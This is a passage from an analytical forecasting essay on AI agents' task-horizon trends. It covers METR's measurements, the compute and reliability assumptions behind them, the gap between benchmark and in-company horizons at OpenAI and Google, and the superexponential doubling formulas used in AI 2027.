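For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR later spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR thought factors other than AI's help with research had probably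 contributed to the gains of late 2025.

This is fairly strong evidence against Todd's explanation, but it comes from one company. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

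Knowing how much of each company's training compute already goes to reinforcement learning would help most to settle the question. Anthropic gave METR data on the compute used in each kind of training but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the assessment how much further reinforcement learning can expand.

### Can better algorithms make up for slower compute?

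People who expect progress to continue despite slower compute growth think AI systems will supply far more research labour, and that more labour can produce better algorithms even with the same number of chips. They therefore reject the assumption that experiments are the only input.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the Anthropic results rule out the strongest version of the compute argument, which holds that progress can go no faster than its slowest-growing input. If that were true, extra research labour would have made little difference, because compute growth had not sped up. But progress at Anthropic became about twice as fast. Davidson's argument assumes that AI's contribution to research caused most of the speed-up, and METR had no decisive evidence for this.

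Davidson still thinks that compute could become a bottleneck later, and that this was always the more plausible version of the argument. Some algorithms may also help only in very large training runs, in which case slower growth in training compute would hold back algorithmic progress however much research labour was available. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

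Suppose that compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. In the version of the model that includes researchers, with the values that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, effective research labour would then have to grow about 6.7-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep horizons growing at the same rate. No company could hire that quickly, so AI would have to do most of the additional work.

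New methods could also make up for slower growth in computing power. Reinforcement learning raised the pace without a matching rise in compute growth, and a later invention might do the same. Forecasters have little basis for predicting when one will arrive, and under the compute model, slower growth in experiments would make one harder to find.

### What a slowdown would do to the base case

In November 2026, the best models were about five doublings short of the base case's 80% horizon of 250 hours. Suppose that compute growth slows at the start of 2028, about 13 months later. At 3.6 months per doubling, the models would have needed 18 months to reach that horizon, so the slowdown affects only the last five months, whereas at seven months per doubling they would have needed 36 months, and it affects the last 23. The same drop in compute growth therefore causes a much longer delay on the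 slower path.

| What changes at the start of 2028 | Wait from November 2026, at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait from November 2026, at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 36 months |
| Compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year | 21 months | 48 months |
| Compute growth halves | 23 months | 59 months |
| The gain from reinforcement learning ends, and the doubling time returns to 7 months | 23 months | – |
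| That gain ends and compute growth halves | 32 months | – |

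## What task horizon would count as transformative?

Nobody has established what task horizon an AI would need to automate the programming or research at an AI company. Forecasters have chosen thresholds ranging from one working month to ten working years, mostly by judgement. In August 2026, three of them conceded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

### The thresholds and the reasons for them

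METR's threshold is one working month, or 167 hours, at a 50% success rate. To justify this threshold, Kwa and colleagues cite Ngo's argument that a "1-month AGI" would do better than people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. They add that new employees start to produce value after about a month. An AI that can handle month-long tasks might therefore learn a company's work as a new employee does, and then do tasks that depend on that knowledge.

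Both reasons are loose. Ngo's system outperforms most experts, but a one-month METR horizon means only a 50% success rate on software and research tasks of that length. Onboarding can take from a few weeks to more than a year. Kwa and colleagues claim only that they can't rule out such a system transforming society.

Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder (SC) is 1.5 months at 80% success, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two working years. The argument for a low value is that METR's own contractors failed so often that their 50% horizon was only about 90 minutes. An AI with a horizon that short might therefore already outperform people at many coding tasks. Jurkovic thinks an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

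The best models passed a 90-minute horizon in 2025 without a superhuman coder (SC) following, so matching the contractors on METR's tasks isn't enough for an SC. Jurkovic's interval is still untested. If the ratio between the best models' 50% and 80% horizons had held since April, their 80% horizon was only about seven hours in November 2026.

Lifland started from the job an SC would have to do. Lifland thought an AI could probably automate large coding projects if it could fairly consistently complete real projects that take the best engineers six months. The 80% interval for that figure is one week to 12 years. Lifland then converted six months of real work into ten years on METR's scale, with an interval of one month to 1,200 years. Lifland and Jurkovic explain that the METR figure is longer because METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback, and because METR timed people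 who were less skilled and less familiar with the work than a company's best staff. Lifland also allowed for some of METR's scoring being unrealistically strict, which would shorten the required horizon.

The AI Futures Model depends on the task horizon required for an automated coder (AC). *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes this horizon as a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had set it at three years with 80% success. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he cut it to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut was one of several changes that made his median date for an AC more than a year earlier.

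This makes some sense, because if a model is more useful than its horizon suggested, full automation may need a shorter horizon than the forecaster thought. But the update includes no calculation that gets from the usefulness of Opus 4.6 to a requirement of one year, and the model's horizon was very uncertain.

### What a higher threshold costs

Lifland's threshold of ten years is 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 months, a difference of 6.3 doublings. If each doubling takes the same time, reaching Lifland's threshold takes 28 months longer at 4.5 months per doubling, or 44 months longer at seven. Kokotajlo lowered his threshold from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings and shortens the forecast by seven months at the faster rate or 11 at the slower.

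Most of the gap between Lifland and Jurkovic comes from Lifland's conversion to METR's scale, which multiplies six months by 20 and adds 4.3 doublings. The remaining two doublings are the difference between six months and 1.5 months.

Each forecaster's uncertainty about the threshold is larger than the gap between their estimates. Lifland's interval spans a factor of 14,400, or 13.8 doublings. Even if the doubling time were known exactly, that would leave a range of more than five years at 4.5 months per doubling, or eight years at seven months. Jurkovic's interval spans a factor of 250, or eight doublings, which is three years at 4.5 months per doubling. Both ranges would be narrower if later doublings took less time.

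### From benchmark tasks to a company's work

A threshold on METR's scale has to account for all the ways a company's work is harder than the benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated that a month-long task of METR's kind would involve files totaling up to 20,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and tests. An AI company's engineers may work with more than 500,000 lines, start from a vague description, and have to make several projects work together.

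In their benchmarks-and-gaps model, the forecasters estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, overcoming each of these obstacles would take. Each total in the table is the sum of their median estimates for large codebases, missing feedback, parallel projects, specialised skills and unforeseen difficulties. The totals exclude the time needed to make the AI faster and cheaper. The last column converts each total into an increase in the required horizon, at 4.5 months per doubling. FutureSearch is a forecasting company, and two of its forecasters contributed estimates.

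| Forecaster | Total of median estimates | Equivalent increase in required horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 10.6 months | 5-fold |
| Lifland | 17.6 months | 15-fold |
| FutureSearch | 48.4 months | 1,700-fold |

Adding medians gives only a rough total. Lifland's 15-fold increase is close to the simpler model's 20-fold conversion, but both come from his judgement, so the agreement is weak support for either. The FutureSearch forecasters gave much larger estimates for codebases and missing feedback. They thought developers might need synthetic training data for very large codebases, and that this data could be hard to generate. All these estimates are guesses about the gap between benchmarks and the workplace, which researchers can also measure directly.

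METR rates tasks by how long newcomers take, which creates another gap. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff to repair METR's own code. If that ratio held for long tasks, a task METR rated at 167 hours would take experienced staff 9 to 33 hours, or about one to four working days.

The ratio probably shrinks as tasks get longer, as Lifland points out, because a newcomer has time to learn the project. If learning it takes two weeks, a repair that takes staff one day would take a newcomer 11 working days, but a six-month project would take only about 8% longer. The difference in familiarity is therefore a good reason to distrust a threshold of a few days, but a weaker reason to raise a threshold of several months.

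Coding is only part of research, and neither the SC nor the AC milestone requires skill at choosing experiments. METR's November 2026 tests included some work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon long enough for an AC could still leave people doing much of the research.

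### The cost of asking for higher reliability

A company can hand work to an agent that fails half the time only if finding and fixing the failures is cheap. Rerunning the agent often won't help. The GPT-5 agent that METR tested failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

Lifland chose an 80% success rate because AI skills are uneven. An AI with the same mix of skills as METR's contractors would finish somewhat fewer than half the tasks within the listed times, partly because METR calculates those times from successful attempts only. A success rate just below 50% would be enough for that AI to match people. But current AIs fail at some tasks however long they have, so Lifland thought they might need a success rate above 90% to match people. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to be better than current AIs at planning and correcting mistakes, and settled on 80%, which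 also matched the data METR publishes.

A simple model by Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a way to calculate the cost of higher reliability. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work that the task would take a person. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the task's length:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t / h)

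As in METR's curve, t is the human time for the task and h is the 50% horizon. Ord calls h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This pattern would arise if a long task were a chain of steps and the agent could not recover from a mistake in any of them.

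Solving for the length at which an agent succeeds with probability p gives:

horizon at p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For p = 0.8, the result is 0.322 × h, or about a third of the 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore adds 1.6 doublings, which take seven months if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months and 11 months if it doubles every seven months.

METR's data suggest that the ratio of an agent's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon is somewhat higher than the 3.1 that Ord's model predicts for every agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for two later models. The horizons of o3 were 92 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6, and those of GPT-5 were 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5.

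Ord considers the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet small enough to be noise. The later models differ from the prediction in the same direction, but METR tested them all on largely the same tasks, so they don't provide independent evidence. The ratios also depend on the choice of curve. METR's March note found that other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, which could bring GPT-5's ratio down to about 2.7.

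The ratio would also exceed 3.1 if tasks of the same length differ in how likely an agent is to fail per minute, as Ord notes they may. Averaged over easy and hard tasks, the success rate would fall quickly at first, as the agent fails the hard ones, and slowly afterwards, which would shorten the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon. GPT-5's uneven record on tasks near its horizon fits that explanation, so a ratio of about five is a better working assumption than three.

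The choice of curve makes more difference at higher success rates. The table compares Ord's model with a METR logistic curve whose steepness makes the 80% horizon one-fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | 50% horizon divided by this horizon, Ord's model | Extra doublings | 50% horizon divided by this horizon, METR's curve | Extra doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 1.6 | 5 | 2.3 |
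| 90% | 6.6 | 2.7 | 13 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 69 | 6.1 | 207 | 7.7 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 9.4 | 3,037 | 11.6 |

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes in Ord's model and 12 minutes on METR's curve. If horizons double every 4.5 months, requiring 99% success instead of 50% would delay the forecast date by 27 to 35 months, about as much as raising the task horizon threshold from 1.5 months to ten years.

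METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design errors, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. Forecasters who think a job needs 99% reliability therefore have to rely on a curve that METR fitted mostly to much lower success rates.

### The thresholds on one scale

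METR's threshold is 167 hours at 50% success, and Jurkovic's is 250 hours at 80%. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, METR's threshold corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 33 hours, well below Jurkovic's. The next table puts the thresholds on the same scale, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Threshold | Required 80% horizon | Doublings from Jurkovic's threshold | Difference at 4.5 months per doubling | Difference at 7 months per doubling |
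|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, one month at 50% | about 33 hours | −2.9 | 13 months earlier | 20 months earlier |
| Jurkovic, SC | 250 hours | 0 | – | – |
| Kokotajlo, AC, from April 2026 | 2,000 hours | 3.0 | 14 months later | 21 months later |
| Kokotajlo, AC, before April 2026 | 6,000 hours | 4.6 | 21 months later | 32 months later |
| Lifland, SC | 20,000 hours | 6.3 | 28 months later | 44 months later |

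The full range of thresholds spans 9.2 doublings, or about three and a half years at the faster rate. METR's threshold is the first that can be tested. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will reach it in mid-2027. It should then become clear whether they can learn a company's work the way a new employee does.

### Tasks that would take a person years

The higher thresholds refer to tasks that nobody has timed. A single attempt at a ten-year task would take 20,000 hours, about eight times as long as all the human attempts at METR's first suite combined. METR would learn the task's length only if the attempt succeeded. It could ask experts to estimate the time instead, but they would have few comparable tasks to go by.

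Such a task is also hard to identify, because work that people can split into independent parts doesn't count as a long task. Suppose 20 engineers build a product in six months. They do ten person-years of work, but no engineer's part takes more than six months. An AI company could automate that project with many agents that each have a horizon of about six months, if the agents could coordinate.

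Lifland's ten-year threshold is six months of real work multiplied by 20 to correct for METR's tasks and timing. It doesn't assume that software companies have many true ten-year tasks, which would take one person a decade, with each step depending on the steps before it. Software companies have few projects like that. The upper end of Lifland's interval, 1,200 years, makes sense only as the result of such a correction, since no person could do a task that long.

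Long projects also involve other people. An engineer on a three-year project gets feedback from managers, works with colleagues and changes plans when the company's needs change. METR's tasks are self-contained, so they don't show whether an agent with a three-year horizon should be able to do such a project alone or only with the same guidance. Two testers could therefore design different three-year tasks and get very different horizons for the same agent.

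### Whether any finite horizon is enough

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon should become infinite. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* helps explain the idea by noting that people can usually do better on a hard task if they spend more time on it, while an AI whose horizon is too short for the task stops improving. If a finite horizon always means that people are still better at the longest projects, a company might keep some engineers until the horizon becomes infinite.

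An AI that outperforms people at everything could still have a finite horizon on METR's measure, because METR records how often an agent succeeds without comparing that rate with people's. Lifland and Jurkovic note that the horizon stays finite as long as success keeps falling with task length. People's horizon on METR's tasks is about 90 minutes, yet they can complete much longer projects.

People's success rate also falls more slowly than Ord's model predicts. If the success rate is 50% on 90-minute tasks, the model predicts about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but METR's contractors succeeded on those more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, though combining the results of stronger and weaker contractors could produce the same pattern. If people are better at this, an AI with the same 50% horizon as a person would do worse on long projects,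 so the 50% horizon alone could not show when AI had caught up.

A large finite horizon would probably be enough in practice, since a company's coding projects have limited lengths, but nobody knows which value to use. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this a huge weakness of their method and said it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AC. They now prefer to define the threshold by how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers, which they consider much less uncertain.

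## How far do benchmark horizons carry over to real work?

AI agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. According to figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026, agents' horizons on the companies' own tasks are roughly 15 to 40 times shorter than on METR's scale. If that gap stays the same, it delays a forecast by about a year and a half. If it keeps widening, the delay could be many years, but the evidence for a widening gap is weak.

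The gap may arise because METR mismeasures how well agents do on its own tasks, because those tasks are easier than a company's work, or both. Measurement error explains much less of the gap than the difference in difficulty does.

### Errors in the measurement

A strong model's horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks in the suite, and METR knows least about how long those take. In January 2026, METR reported that it had human times for only five of the 31 TH1.1 tasks it rated at eight hours or more, and that it had estimated the other 26. In its March note, METR compared such estimates with people's times on the same tasks and found that about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. A single person's time is only a little more accurate, at a factor of three.

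Errors of this size push the best models' 50% horizons too high. Some of the longest tasks in any suite are rated that long because somebody overestimated them, and an agent that passes one gets credit for more hours than the task takes. To estimate the bias, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise. This lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raised their 80% horizons by about 20%. METR is very unsure of the result and can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60% in the 50% horizons. A 30% cut is half a doubling, which takes less than two months at METR's latest rate.

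Once a model can do most of the tasks in the suite, its horizon also starts to depend on details that should hardly matter. Cotra gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR recalculated the estimate as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though its record had improved. Without failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

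The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the few RE-Bench problems, which the model was unusually good at. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. Increasing their number from 14 to 31 lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But by May 2026 models had become too capable for the expanded suite as well, and METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

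Two outside reanalyses tested METR's method. In October 2026, Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. METR assumes that every doubling of human time adds equal difficulty. Fithian instead used a spline, a flexible curve whose shape follows the data, and combined it with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers at the same time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new horizons also predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's did.

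The best models now have time horizons well beyond 30 minutes, which means that finding hardly changes the forecast. Whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours is unknown, since TH1.1 had no tasks that long.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check focused on the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. It added the uncertainty from having few attempts per task, from estimated task lengths, and from people who tried a task and failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which would roughly cancel METR's 30% cut for noise. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

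A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take just over four months at 3.6 months each. Measurement error could move a forecast by years only if the error grew with task length, as it would if METR had given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the results, which isn't true of most work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents succeed less often on messier tasks. METR later found that agents' performance also drops substantially when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use, for example because nobody else can maintain it.

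Agents do better on tasks that are tidier than METR's. In March 2026, Cotra pointed to projects with extremely precise specifications, such as writing a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. Agents had completed some of them, though not perfectly. She estimated their horizon on such work at more than 100 hours, when the best measured horizon on METR's suite was about 12 hours. So the precision of the instructions alone could change the horizon by a factor of eight or more.

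Tasks that call for judgement are at the other extreme. Newsroom America reports that in the November tests by Kinniment and colleagues, none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful to METR's staff. Researchers can't calculate a time horizon from a score of zero, because fitting the curve requires some successes. A single score of zero also doesn't show how fast models are improving.

AI may also improve more slowly at tasks where success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction, because reinforcement learning is harder to use on them.

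Researchers at OpenAI are a little less pessimistic, though they still criticise agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This is the researchers' own account rather than a measurement, but it suggests that agents' judgement is improving.

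### What OpenAI and Google reported

Data from inside AI companies bear most directly on the forecasts, since the forecasts are about automating those companies' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish the tasks that researchers hand them, with nobody stepping in. The Rundown AI gives these success rates:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
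|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a logistic curve like METR's to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, assuming each group of tasks sits at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. On METR's own tasks, the best models had reached roughly 40 hours by November, 18 times as long.

These averages combine tasks with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If researchers delegated equal numbers of both, the average success rate would be 52%. If checks made up 70% of the tasks, the average would rise to 63% even if the agents hadn't improved.

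The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. Its coverage of an earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), also says that agents were doing more troubleshooting and monitoring of research runs, which is close to the work they do best. But the report itself found that agents were also taking on increasingly complex tasks.

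The same September report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which the company means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be reconciled with a horizon of about two hours because the system has human help. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. METR's agents get no such help, so only the unaided success rates are comparable with its horizons.

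Google's own evidence is also more modest than the benchmark trend. Its October 2026 safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but did find that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, Naam compared models' estimated METR horizons with horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google. He derived the estimates from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizon for matched models was 33 times the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. The horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were longer still, at 111 and 114 times the internal ones.

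A second comparison uses the field's best models instead of matched ones. Naam estimates their 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Twelve minutes is in line with OpenAI's published success rates. The curve through the October figures gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, although this requires extending the curve far below two hours. The 33-fold ratio also looks sound, because 33 times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, and METR's measurements suggest the best models had an 80% horizon of about seven hours in November. The 133-fold ratio is harder to believe, because it requires a benchmark horizon almost four times that long two months earlier.

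Naam lists three objections to his own argument, one of which is that the capabilities index may not be the ideal measure. Converting index scores to horizons adds error, but the agreement with METR's own data limits how much. Even if the conversion were wrong by a factor of two, the gap would still be at least 16-fold.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published figures of the same detail and quality. Anthropic does publish an estimate of how much of its research and development Claude leads, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under supervision, so nobody can convert the figure into a horizon. METR saw more when it assessed the company, but Anthropic redacted most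 of the key evidence. An Anthropic lead could explain the 133-fold ratio, which compares the best models from any company with OpenAI's work, but not the 33-fold gap between models and tasks from the same company.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers try ideas that turn out not to work, and some of the tasks they delegate may have no solution. If a fifth of the tasks at each length had no solution, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of them. If the share were 15%, leaving those tasks out would raise OpenAI's 80% horizon in October from 16 minutes to about 33, which would halve the gap. METR, by contrast, tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite.

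Much of the gap may also come from how the two organisations count hours. METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers take, while OpenAI's are based on its own researchers, who know the code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a 12-minute task there would take one to three and a half hours on METR's scale, leaving only a two- to sevenfold gap to be explained by messiness and other factors. Applying the ratio to OpenAI is a guess, because it comes from one organisation's repairs.

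This explanation makes the gap easier to understand but doesn't remove it, because an AI company deciding whether it still needs its engineers will compare agents with the people who know its code, not with newcomers.

### Is the gap constant or widening?

If horizons on real work are shorter than benchmark horizons by a constant factor, the effect on a forecast is the same as multiplying the required horizon by that factor. A factor of 33 adds about five doublings, which take 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and 35 months if they double every seven months. The base case requires an 80% horizon of 250 hours. At the faster rate, the best models would reach that horizon on METR's tasks in about May 2028 and, with a gap of 33, on a company's own work in about November 2029.

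Some forecasters have already allowed for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland's ten-year threshold includes a 20-fold correction for it, so multiplying the threshold by another 33 would count the gap twice. Replacing the 20 with 33 moves the forecast date less than three months later.

A widening gap is worse, because it means that the horizon on real work has a longer doubling time, and the extra time applies to every doubling still to come. If benchmark horizons double every b months and horizons on real work every w months, then:

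months for the gap to double = 1 / (1/b − 1/w)

With b at 3.6 and w at 5, the gap doubles about every 13 months. Going from OpenAI's 12 minutes to 250 hours takes 10.3 doublings, so the wait depends mainly on w:

| Doubling time on the company's own work | Wait from October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months (constant gap) | 3.1 years |
| 5 months | 4.3 years |
| 7 months | 6 years |
| 19 months | 16 years |

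The doubling times of five and 19 months both come from OpenAI's success rates. With a separate curve for each month, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. On the same two curves, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months.

Naam bases his claim that the gap is widening on the 80% horizon, which he finds grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. But this could happen even while agents improve quickly. In OpenAI's figures, the success rate rose proportionally more on the longest tasks than on shorter ones, so the October curve is flatter. Extending a flatter curve back to very short tasks makes it look as if agents had hardly improved on them.

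The slope between two points is weak evidence for that conclusion. In METR's March note, fits with one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than fits with a separate slope for each model. If March and October share a slope, both of OpenAI's horizons double about every 3.5 months, as fast as METR's.

Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So, even without fitting a curve, we can conclude that the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, unless the change in the mix of tasks explains the improvement.

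Other evidence also favours a roughly constant gap. METR saw similar growth on messier tasks and in other kinds of work. At 50% success, the best measured METR horizon was 14 times OpenAI's internal one in March and about 18 times in the autumn. That change is far smaller than the error in the March measurement.

A 19-month doubling time also implies an oddly small gap in the past. The gap would double every 4.4 months, so the 33-fold gap of October 2026 would have been less than twofold in March 2025. But unfamiliarity with the code was already making METR's contractors at least five times slower than its staff.

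For work that somebody can check, the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons will probably stay constant or widen slowly. OpenAI's figures cover only seven months at one company, and they are compatible with a five-month doubling time on real work, which would add about 14 months to the wait. The case for a widening gap is strongest for research judgement, where reinforcement learning has the least feedback to learn from and METR has not yet found a useful test design for measuring a trend.

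## Will each doubling come faster than the last?

Each doubling may come faster than the last, but the measurements so far can't show it. Forecasters who expect faster doublings rely mainly on arguments about what very long tasks require, which apply best to tasks that take a person weeks or more. This assumption can move a forecast by more than a year. The base case needs about ten doublings to reach an 80% horizon of 250 hours. It gets there in December 2028 if every doubling takes 4.5 months, or in August 2027 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

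### Faster in time or easier to achieve

Growth can be superexponential in calendar time, meaning each doubling takes fewer months than the last, or in effective compute, meaning each doubling takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. People often use the word without saying which they mean, and growth can be superexponential in one sense but not the other.

Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and that the first doubling of the horizon requires a 2.4-fold increase, which takes 4.5 months. If each doubling then needs 10% less growth than the last, measured on a logarithmic scale, the tenth requires only a 1.4-fold increase, which takes 1.7 months. But if growth in effective compute has slowed to 2.4-fold a year by then, the tenth doubling takes 4.5 months, the same as the first. A chart of horizons against dates might therefore show no acceleration, even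 though later doublings need a much smaller proportional increase in effective compute.

Conversely, doublings can take less calendar time without becoming easier if AI speeds up research and effective compute grows faster as a result. The AI 2027 forecast includes this effect in every case, so even its "exponential" case speeds up in calendar time. Lifland and Jurkovic measure progress in months at the 2024 pace, a unit that works much like effective compute, and their 10% applies to those months. The calculations below leave out AI's help with research, so a month of progress takes a calendar month.

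### The AI 2027 formula

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, n doublings take:

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/0.1, or 10T. With T at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in the time that ten steady doublings would take.

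Solving for n gives the horizon at any earlier time. If s is the fraction by which each doubling shortens, H₀ the starting horizon and t the number of months since the start, then:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − s × t / T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − s))

With AI 2027's values, this becomes H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). After 4.5 months the bracket equals 0.9 and the horizon has doubled. The bracket reaches zero at 45 months, and after that the formula gives complex numbers, which are meaningless as task lengths. The forecast only uses the formula until the horizon reaches the required length, which happens before then, so this failure alone doesn't make the formula a bad approximation for the dates that matter.

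The table applies the formula to the base case, which starts at 15 minutes in March 2025. It also shows Lifland's much higher threshold of 20,000 hours.

| Each doubling shortens by | Wait for 250 hours | Date for 250 hours | Wait for 20,000 hours | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 months | December 2028 | 73 months | Never |
| 5% | 36 months | March 2028 | 51 months | September 2032 |
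| 10% | 29 months | August 2027 | 37 months | December 2028 |
| 15% | 24 months | March 2027 | 28 months | September 2027 |

The date for an infinite horizon depends only on T and s. With T at 4.5 months and s at 10%, the horizon passes every threshold, however high, before the end of 2028. Lifland's threshold comes 28 months after Jurkovic's if the doubling time stays constant, eight months after if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and four months after if each is 15% shorter. Forecasters who assume strong acceleration can therefore disagree widely about the required horizon and still publish similar dates.

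The starting horizon matters just as little. A reader of the AI 2027 forecast ran its simulation with a current horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. This is 60 billion times shorter and adds almost 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. Yet the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still around the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

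In the formula, the extra 36 doublings lengthen the base case from 29 months to just under 45. Some of the simulation's runs also drew a shorter first doubling. If that doubling takes 2.5 months, for example, the horizon becomes infinite after 25 months, and AI's help with research makes the date earlier still. The median moved further than the peak because the forecasters gave superexponential growth only a 40 to 45% chance, so more than half of the runs went through the extra doublings without it.

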